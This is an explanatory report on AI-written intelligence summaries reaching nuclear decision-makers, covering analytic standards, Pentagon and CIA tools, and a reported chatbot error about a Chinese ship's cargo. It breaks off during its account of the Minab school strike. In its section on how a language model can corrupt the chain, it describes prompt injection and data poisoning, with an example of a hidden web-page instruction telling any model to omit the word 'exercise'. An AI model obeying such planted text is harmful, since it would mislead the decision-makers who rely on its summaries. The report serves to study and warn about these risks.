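# AI summaries of military intelligence and the risk of error or manipulation in a nuclear crisis

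## How intelligence reaches a nuclear decision

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use language models to translate, sort, combine and summarise what they collect about other countries. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. Some of this output concerns the forces of nuclear-armed states, and some may reach the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If a summary is wrong, because the model made something up or an adversary caused the error, those people may base their decision on a false account of what the other side is doing.

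Much public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons is about the danger of giving a machine authority to launch. Governments have begun to rule that out, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must not replace human judgement in the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, counts launch automation among the gravest risks but considers it well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. He sees a subtler problem in AI that gives leaders false confidence in their information. A commitment to human control over nuclear use does not by itself determine who or what prepares that information, so a president with sole control of the decision could still act on a paragraph that no analyst wrote or checked.

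### From an intercepted message to a president

Leaders delegate intelligence work because they cannot do it themselves. Martin points out in *AI and Expertise* that a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations. A military planner also cannot walk around an enemy's missile site. Intelligence agencies recruit people with access, photograph the sites from satellites and intercept communications, then try to make sense of the results.

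*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a fictional crisis near the Baltic in which intelligence reports indicate that Russia has raised the alert of its strategic forces and is dispersing its mobile long-range missiles. Suppose that one of those reports began as a radio message in which an officer tells a missile brigade to be ready to leave its garrison by morning. This is signals intelligence, which agencies draw from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. An order to be ready to leave does not show that the brigade has left, and armies disperse missiles for exercises and protection as well as for attack.

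The message arrives in Russian among a mass of others, so someone has to translate it and decide whether it deserves an analyst's attention, a step called triage. AI already does some of this work. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that the US National Security Agency has a programme that automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, and that its analysts use it to find the relevant messages among millions of intercepts. A mistranslation at this stage carries into every later step. A triage error is harder to notice, because no analyst sees a message that the software ranks too low.

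The translated message then goes out as a raw report, and an analyst combines it with other material, such as a satellite image of the garrison, an embassy cable and local posts about a convoy. A language model can do much of this work, often through retrieval, in which the model searches a store of documents and answers from what it finds. The Cipher Brief gives the example of the CIA's OSIRIS platform, which summarises open-source material and lets analysts question it through a chatbot. An old problem at this stage is circular reporting, in which one original claim returns through several channels and analysts count it as independent confirmation. If the embassy heard about the brigade from an allied service, which got it from the same intercept, the analyst has only one source. A summary that opens with "multiple sources report" would wrongly present the intercept, the allied service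 and the embassy as three separate sources.

From this material the analyst writes finished intelligence, an analysed and formatted report for commanders or officials that recommends no policy. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief describes finished intelligence as an attempt to bound uncertainty that policymakers are free to dismiss. Language models can also be used to draft these reports. The CIA plans to put AI assistants into all its analysis platforms to draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. In April 2026 the agency disclosed that it had produced a report with no human involvement, apparently its first, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

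Few senior people have time for the full report. Staff officers cut it down to a paragraph in a daily summary, then to a line on a slide or a talking point. A language model can do this in seconds. Even when people do the cutting, the finished document leaves out the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered and the doubts about the source, as another article in The Cipher Brief observes. By the time it reaches a slide, "be ready to leave by morning" may well have become "missile units are dispersing", without anyone having lied. Language models add speed and volume to this familiar problem. They also add uniformity, because if many offices use the same model, all their summaries may lose the same qualifier at once.

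The chain ends with a briefing to the president. In a crisis, the briefing covers the likelihood of achieving national or military objectives with nuclear weapons, and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications, according to the US Department of Defense. The president hears from the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior commanders, but doesn't need anyone's agreement. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. The advisers therefore influence the decision almost entirely through what they tell the president. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, so the policymaker may be the first person to read them critically.

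### Nuclear command and the systems around it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide and give nuclear orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version consists of about 250 ground, space and airborne systems. US doctrine separates NC3 from nuclear command and control (NC2), which is the president's exercise of authority. NC3 is the means of carrying out NC2's five functions, which Shanahan lists as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction.

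Intelligence enters a nuclear decision through situation monitoring. The official definition covers collecting, maintaining, assessing and disseminating information on forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events of interest. Most of this information comes from agencies and computer networks that are not considered nuclear. Strategists in the 1980s acknowledged the role of intelligence by often writing NC3I, where the I stands for intelligence, according to the Nautilus Institute.

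Observers disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, had judged it highly likely that integration was under way, partly because US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, had described AI as central to modernising the system. They inferred this from official statements and laboratory partnerships, since much of the system is secret. The dispute matters less for intelligence summaries because Shanahan regards indirect integration, through intelligence systems, conventional weapons and decision aids that feed into NC3, as all but certain. He adds that leaders may not know that AI has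 shaped what they are reading.

### Minutes and days

A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Detection, assessment and the emergency conference must all fit within that time, so some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes. The president would therefore have little time to read, and would receive an assessment of the warning data and a set of options in a conference that, according to Hays, follows a structured script.

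Other routes to a nuclear decision are slower. A conventional war in Europe might escalate, an adversary might make a limited strike, or the United States might consider using nuclear weapons first. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, distinguishes decision windows of a few minutes from those of hours or a few days; Shanahan allows for weeks. Text summaries matter most in these longer crises. Leaders read them, ask for more, and move forces based on them, and the other side sees those movements.

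Chambers and colleagues treat situation assessment as the first phase of any nuclear decision, and recommend better "pre-tactical warning", the early recognition of signs that an adversary is about to act. Faster summaries could help a government identify those signs earlier, giving it more time to develop options and consult allies. But this benefit depends on identifying the signs accurately. Chambers and colleagues also name bad assumptions, groupthink and information overload as causes of miscalculation other than haste, and a mistaken summary would introduce a bad assumption even if it arrived early.

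A slow crisis also affects any fast decision at the end of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the option to launch promptly argue that a president would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous warning data for an all-out attack in the current security environment. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on that environment. After two weeks of briefings about dispersing missiles, the same data would look much worse. If those briefings rested on a misread intercept, that error would have made the president more likely to mistake the data for an attack.

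### Why missile warning uses two kinds of sensor

The United States protects its missile warning against the failure of any one instrument. Its warning and attack assessment system draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellite sensors, an approach called dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, while a radar detects radio waves that bounce off the object in flight. Reflected sunlight might register on the satellite's sensor as a rocket plume, but the radar would not detect it.

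If the infrared and radar systems make independent errors, the chance that both give a false alarm in a given period is the product of their individual chances. For illustration, if each chance is one in a thousand, the joint chance is one in a million. But a common cause, such as a faulty computer that handles both feeds, could produce false alarms in both. The joint chance can then never fall below the chance of that happening, however good the sensors are, so a second sensor that shares the first one's weakness adds little protection.

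According to Saltini and colleagues, an alert in the American system requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems and then goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where officials check it against further sources. Hays thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, but in both accounts a second sensor has to confirm the attack.

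Written intelligence has no equally strict rule. Two reports from different agencies can be worded differently and still come from one intercept. If the same language model summarised both, the summaries also share its errors. The value of *c*, as used above, may then be large, and the people in the briefing room probably won't know it.

### What US standards require of a written report

Written intelligence relies on professional standards. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction led Congress to require, in a 2004 law, regular evaluation of analysts' methods. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually cited as Intelligence Community Directive 203, now sets the rules for the US intelligence agencies.

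The directive requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the possibility that an adversary is practising deception. It also fixes the vocabulary of probability. An analyst who estimates how likely something is must use one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range:

| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
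|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

A model that changes "likely" to "very likely" to improve a sentence's rhythm also changes the estimate, and a reader who knows the scale of probability terms will think the event is more probable than the analysts did.

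An analyst's confidence in a judgement depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it, not on how likely the event is, so an analyst may think an attack unlikely and have little confidence in that view. Directive 203 forbids stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. But it does not define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies use them inconsistently.

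Analysts must also distinguish between underlying information, assumptions and judgements. In the Baltic example, the information is that an officer told a brigade to be ready to leave. One assumption is that the officer did not stage the message for American listeners. The judgement might be that the brigade will probably disperse within two days. Directive 203 asks the analyst to state an assumption when the argument depends on it, explain what follows if it is wrong, and assess plausible alternatives, such as an exercise. "Brigade likely dispersing, high confidence" is shorter and easier to brief, but it loses these distinctions and breaks the rule about confidence.

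A companion directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, instructs analysts to cite the most original suitable source for each judgement and encourages them to state which sources meaningfully corroborate one another. This is written intelligence's closest equivalent to the two-sensor rule, because a reader who can trace three reports to one intercept will not count them as three independent sources. If a crisis makes full sourcing infeasible, the agency may send the report without it and reissue a complete version within 30 days. This exception is sensible given the pressure on analysts, but many crises would be over within that time.

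The sourcing rules cover only the types of product that agencies designate. They do not clearly cover a summary that a staff officer requests from a chatbot on the way to a meeting. MeriTalk reported that the intelligence director's office has since issued guidance on citing AI-generated reports and services. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says the underlying standards date from a time when secrets were scarce and written reports were long, and commanders can now also buy analysis from commercial firms.

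### How a language model can corrupt the chain

Three faults could put a false statement into such a summary. The model may hallucinate, which means presenting as fact a statement that is false or that its sources do not support. A faithful summary contains only what its sources support, though it will still be wrong if they are. An adversary may also manipulate the model through what it reads, most directly by prompt injection, which means placing text in a document that the model will treat as an instruction. For example, a web page about the missile brigade might contain a hidden instruction for any model to omit the word "exercise". The adversary may also poison the data by planting false or crafted material in a model's training text or in the documents it searches. These methods can overlap, since a planted document may contain both a false account of the brigade and an instruction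 to treat it as true.

An alert reader could catch any of these errors before it reached a president, but automation bias makes that less likely. People tend to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Shanahan expects this tendency to be strongest when time is short, the facts are ambiguous and stress is extreme. He warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

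## What public records show about the AI tools in use

How much these faults matter depends on how armed forces and intelligence agencies use language models. The public evidence is mostly American and varies in quality. Some claims are documented, meaning that an official paper or a named official supports them. Others are only reported, by journalists or researchers who rely on unnamed people and unpublished papers. The rest is unknown to the public, though governments may know it. Even the documented claims need some caution, because officials often make them at technology conferences, where they have more reason to talk about speed than about mistakes.

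### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The clearest document is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". It sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth set up seven projects with monthly progress reports. Agent Network is to build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for battle management and decision support. GenAI.mil is to give the department's three million people the leading commercial AI models "at all classification levels". Project Grant is to turn deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure", but the wording is too vague to tell whether this includes nuclear deterrence.

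Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he gave a board that meets monthly the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He also ordered metrics for deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but none for how often a model misstates its sources. The 30-day rule would make such a measurement hard to keep current, because an office that spent three months testing a model on intercepts could finish after the replacement had arrived.

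These are documented orders, and they do not show whether the orders were carried out. The public text does not mention nuclear command, but it refers to a classified annex with further projects, so the omission is weak evidence that none of them concerns nuclear forces.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has far more users than any other tool on the public record, but it is probably less relevant to a nuclear crisis than most of them. The Pentagon opened the portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). A plan to add Anthropic's Claude collapsed after the Pentagon refused Anthropic's demand to bar the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons.

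Officials have published several user counts. The portal passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and reached about 1.3 million in the spring. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief put the figure at 1.5 million in June. It was 1.7 million by the end of August, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). In September, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported an official's claim of still wider use. These figures count people rather than tasks, so someone who fills in a travel form adds as much to the total as someone who summarises a report on Russian missiles.

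The portal handles sensitive but unclassified information, so nobody should be summarising secret reports on it. Officials told reporters that they do not intend its models for combat, according to Military Times. The Pentagon is developing separate tools for classified networks. An intercepted order to a missile brigade would belong on those networks, about which much less is public. The promise of models at all classification levels remains unfulfilled on this portal.

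GenAI.mil could still affect a crisis indirectly, for example when a staff officer uses it to catch up on foreign news before a meeting. Its version of Gemini checks answers against stored Google search results, which the Pentagon presents as a protection against hallucination. Some service members worry that those results could corrupt the answers, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The worry is reasonable, because an adversary can plant text on the open web that the model relies on, even if the portal itself is secure.

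### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven is much closer to the intelligence that commanders use. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to the drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. The project has since produced two sets of tools. NGA Maven, run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), detects objects in satellite and aerial imagery. Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, combines those detections with data from many other sources on a shared map.

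All US combatant commands use Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Taken literally, that includes Strategic Command. But Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) treats the combatant commands as regional theatres, and Strategic Command has no region. Strategic Command therefore probably uses Maven, but this is not well established, and what it might use the system for is unknown.

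Most accounts of Maven focus on how it finds targets in images, but its language models matter more for written intelligence. The fullest description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers saw unpublished Palantir papers. One tool, Maven Threads, lets people analyse documents they upload, and another provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information. A former technology chief of the programme said in a book interview that language models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. If so, the models already assist with the most important judgement in the Baltic example, which is whether a brigade is leaving its garrison for an exercise or for war. All this counts as reported, because the papers are not public and the former chief described what the models can do without saying how often analysts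 rely on them.

It is uncertain which language model Maven uses. Anthropic's Claude supplied its language functions at first. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreements to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would run in Maven. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a known model's error rate in laboratory tests applies to Maven.

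The number of users is also less certain than it appears. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, starting from 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. That same month, Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, gave 20,000 as the number of active users of NGA Maven, the imagery programme he oversaw as the agency's director. CSIS's starting figure may therefore be for NGA Maven rather than the Maven system whose users it was estimating.

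The war with Iran in 2026 is the largest reported use of these systems in combat. CSIS credits Maven Smart System with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Bloomberg (2026) reports that the version in use had Claude built in. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) also names intelligence analysis and planning in Iran as the most notable recent military use of AI. These sources do not separate what language models wrote from what image-recognition software detected, so outsiders cannot tell how many summaries commanders read or how good they were.

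The usual measures of success in these accounts are speed and staff numbers. In exercises, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller cell also has about a hundredth as many people to notice when something looks wrong.

### Reports that machines write

The best-documented case of intelligence that no person handles before it leaves an agency comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that Whitworth announced in 2025 that NGA puts a standard label on such products, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence, the analysis of imagery and maps). The label distinguishes between products in which a machine interpreted the image and those in which it only handled distribution. Whitworth said combatant commanders, the defense secretary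 and the president need to know this so that they can ask further questions, which strongly suggests that the products can reach them.

Whitworth described the interpretation and distribution of images, so a machine-made product could be a picture with boxes around the missile launchers and a line of standard text. His description does not establish that language models write prose for the president. NGA has separately announced that it was preparing to introduce generative AI, which includes language models, and Whitworth said it was starting to train commercial models on its own past reports. Together these statements show that the agency intended to use language models with its written reporting, but its progress is unknown.

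Semafor described the CIA's first AI-generated report as written without human involvement. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate a report. SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls the report "AI-assisted" in its account, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. These two accounts document the use of AI to generate a report, but not the absence of human involvement. An analyst might have chosen the question, selected the sources and corrected the draft, or done none of these. The report's subject and readers are unknown.

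Ellis's plans are clearer. According to Defense One, the AI assistants that the CIA plans to put on its analysis platforms will also compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. That could be useful, since software can easily flag a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence. But if the same model drafts and checks a judgement, it may miss its own mistakes. In June 2026 John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, spoke of "widespread adoption" and said the agency would not "make perfect the enemy of good" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He added that good intelligence would always require human judgement.

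Two smaller examples show AI tools in use close to people who make decisions under pressure. SCSP names ChatDIA, a tool associated with the Defense Intelligence Agency, among those that technical teams deploy with US Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China and North Korea. A Pentagon team also built an agent that writes spot reports, short notices of an event in progress, for the White House task force on the football World Cup. The team's leader said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that the agent cut the time needed from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Ninety seconds leaves little time to check a report against its sources. Public safety at a tournament is very different from nuclear war, but a watch officer would use the same report format in a crisis.

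### Officials on AI in nuclear command

US commanders have said publicly that they want AI to help with nuclear command. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". In November he said he wanted AI to help him answer a request from the president with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted it to make his command more efficient with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance products, but ruled out any machine that would decide for itself. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) collects these remarks. In testimony to Congress in 2025, Cotton said that AI would "enable and accelerate" decisions.

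At a conference in March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman, a planner for the Air Force's nuclear forces, argued that the next NC3 system must include AI because there would be more data than people could process in time. He also said that if someone corrupts the data, there is no way to tell whether the output is right, so a human must make sure it is. But a person who can't keep up with the data is poorly placed to detect that some of it is false.

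Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has emphasized the danger more. In August 2026 he warned that adversaries could use AI to speed up attacks and targeting in ways that leave less time for decisions and increase the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. He told intelligence technologists that commanders must protect "the integrity of the information that underpins our decisions". Correll was speaking mainly about what others might do to the United States, but an invented claim in an American AI summary would damage the same information even if no adversary were involved.

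In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some continuing work such as cybersecurity for NC3. The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This assessment differs less from the generals' statements than it may seem, because Cotton's own examples were planning and intelligence products, which the Pentagon treats as ordinary military business. AI could therefore be a low priority inside NC3 and still contribute a good deal to what its users read, an indirect route that Shanahan considers all but certain.

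A September 2026 plan by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, would combine missile-warning and space-warning data. The plan concerns sensor readings, not written reports, but if one program processed both sensor feeds, a fault in that program could affect both, which would weaken the two-sensor rule.

### Other nuclear-armed states

A bad summary in Moscow or Islamabad could do as much harm as one in Washington, but the American record contains little about other countries' tools. The most useful details concern Britain. Its foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024, according to Semafor. The encyclopedia entry *Project Maven* reports that Britain announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 to develop AI for military decisions and targeting. It also reports that NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025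 for its operational command. British and French officers serve there, but this does not show which tools either country uses to inform its own nuclear decisions.

In 2024, China and the United States reached an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. The agreement contains no information about how Chinese analysts prepare reports.

These American records do not establish whether language models summarise intelligence for nuclear decision-makers in Russia, France, India, Pakistan or Israel. That is not evidence that those countries have held back. The United States may look more exposed to this risk than other countries simply because more of its activity is visible, since American officials give speeches to potential suppliers and a specialised press reports them.

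### Errors, checks and nuclear briefings

No public document gives an error rate for any of these tools when they summarise intelligence. The government may well have relevant findings. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists two classified evaluations, one from 2023 on language technology in the Pentagon's intelligence agencies and one from February 2026 on how NGA integrated Maven. Classification can keep adversaries from exploiting a system's weaknesses, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether those weaknesses are serious.

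Public records show slightly more about how the Pentagon checks its AI tools. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and some were targeting or surveillance tools, so the survey can't show how analysts treat AI summaries. It does show that monitoring is not routine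 across the department. Bloomberg reported that a March 2026 memo promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for Maven once it became a formal programme, but this reveals little about current standards.

It is unknown whether AI-written text has reached a nuclear briefing, and even insiders may find it hard to tell. NGA's label applies to the product that leaves the agency. If a staff officer combines one sentence from a labelled report with two from an analyst on a slide for Strategic Command, and doesn't copy the label, nobody in the briefing room will know which sentence came from a machine.

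## Reported failures, with and without AI

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report written with a chatbot's help circulated in the US military. Its readers apparently did not know that a chatbot had been involved. The report contained a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to board the ship.

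The episode reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) is the closest public case to a bad AI summary in a nuclear crisis, because it involved a language model, secret intelligence and a nuclear-armed state. The evidence for it is thin, however. The report, published by CNN on 18 September, relied on four unnamed sources. The American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, during the same war, has a longer public record, but AI's role in it is harder to determine. Armed forces also made comparable mistakes between 1964 and 1983, long before language models existed.

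### The report on the Chinese ship

The episode began with intelligence reporting on the ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. An analyst asked a chatbot about the reporting. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

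Some details have more sources than others. All four sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Only one person called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Outsiders can't tell whether the four sources learned of the episode independently or from the same colleague or internal account.

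Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Nobody has said publicly who checked the report, what made them check, or how long it had been circulating before they did. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, it is also unclear which procedures, if any, the report had passed before it reached the people planning the operation, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a mistake. The text of the report is secret, so outsiders don't know whether it named its sources or gave a level of confidence.

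CNN treats the error as a hallucination, which is plausible, but other explanations also fit the facts. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a manifest may describe them in two or three vague words. The chatbot may have picked the most alarming meaning of an ambiguous entry, which a tired human analyst could also have done. Or the intercepts may have been misleading, in which case part of the chatbot's answer could have summarized them accurately. Nothing in the story suggests that an adversary planted anything.

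CNN also could not establish whether the tool was a commercial chatbot or a government product. GenAI.mil is only for unclassified work, so either the analyst used a tool on a classified network, or somebody put secret material into an unclassified one. Which kind of tool it was may not matter much for accuracy, because a former senior US official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

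The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An answer in a chat window looks like a chatbot's, so a careful reader might wonder where the claim came from. Once the same claim is in the standard format, with the usual headings and phrasing, it looks like the work of someone who has weighed the sources as the US analytic standards require. The format used to be weak evidence that a trained person had done this, because it took some effort to produce. A language model can now produce it in seconds from a claim that nobody has examined.

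### Whether the checks worked

One can read the episode as a success for human checking. A chatbot made an error, as people also do, but officials went back to the basis for the report, found the mistake and stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. Armed forces plan such operations in stages, partly so that someone has a reason to ask difficult questions before the final stage. A boarding party has to know what it is looking for and whether it might be dangerous to handle, so the planning itself may have led someone to ask about the cargo.

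The incident could just as easily be read as a lucky escape. The analyst, the first readers and the people who drew up the plan to intercept all missed the mistake, and aircraft were already flying by the time someone caught it. Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single set of rules for verifying what the tools produce, so perhaps no rule required the check that caught the mistake.

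Which of these readings is right depends on how the error was caught, which is not public. A mandatory review would probably apply to the next false report too, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next report might reach an officer who isn't. Either way, the check came late and took time, which the military had because it was planning to board a slow cargo ship. A president who has to respond to a missile warning within ten minutes would not have time to send anyone back to the original intercepts.

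A boarding would not necessarily have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. American intelligence had made this mistake without using a chatbot. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The circumstances in 2026 were more dangerous because the United States was already fighting in the region and armed troops would have gone aboard, apparently without the agreement that made the Saudi inspection possible.

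One of CNN's sources said that other hallucinations had turned up in the intelligence agencies since the tools spread. Several said that young analysts are more inclined to trust the tools uncritically, and that older officials see pressure to publish faster. These are impressions from people with some reason to worry, and they don't show how often such errors happen.

### What happened after the story came out

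The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* includes a statement from a Defense Department official that neither confirms nor denies the story. The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations as a matter of policy, and said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

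Other outlets repeated the story within days, in a good example of circular reporting. The Daily Beast, NDTV and TechRadar all relied on CNN, so a reader who found the story in all four places still had only one account of it. The details also changed. CNN attributed to one person both the remark that the report was false and the remark that it almost started a war. TechRadar attributed them to two different people, and The Daily Beast credited the second to "insiders". CNN wrote of components of a weapons programme, but TechRadar wrote "nuclear arms on board" in its headline. An analyst could change the details of an intercept about a missile brigade in the same way without using a language model, and the consequences could be serious.

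On 19 or 20 September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to call for an investigation. The senators asked them to give inspectors general unrestricted access to information on the ship incident, the Minab strike and any similar undisclosed failures. In the letter, quoted in Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use*, they blamed a policy that put speed and "experimentation" ahead of governance. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 order on AI in national security.

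They also wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that no distributed intelligence contains AI-generated errors, particularly when it might prompt action against a nuclear-armed adversary. No agency could literally meet that standard, because people have never managed to write intelligence without errors. A more realistic standard would require someone to trace a claim to its original source before forces act on it.

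The letter from Warner and Reed does not independently confirm the ship story, because they cited "public reports" of both incidents. Gulf News noted that the material they released did not independently establish either failure. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and Reed holds the same position on Armed Services, so they can ask for classified briefings. They may have known more than they could say, or they may have learned about the ship from CNN.

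In October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited both incidents in a letter to President Trump that was mainly about his own reported use of a chatbot. They wrote that the ship episode "could have easily precipitated a war with China" and asked for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. No inspector general appears to have published a finding about the ship.

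China's public reaction came mostly from commentators. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants the two countries to set up ways to stop technical failures from growing into security crises. Shen thinks they could do this without sharing military models or sensitive data. It is unknown whether Chinese officials noticed the American preparations at the time. If they did, they would have seen armed Americans getting ready to seize a Chinese ship, and could not have known that a chatbot was the reason.

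### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, probably because of an old database entry. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Later accounts give somewhat lower totals, including at least 123 children.

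The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. An online search could have found the school's website and active social media presence, but US intelligence records still listed the place as a military facility.

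The Pentagon began an investigation in March and has kept its report secret. The known findings come from officials who spoke to journalists, mainly at Bloomberg. According to those officials, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reconstructs this sequence from Bloomberg's reporting. The US government therefore had the information that would have saved the school about seven years before the strike.

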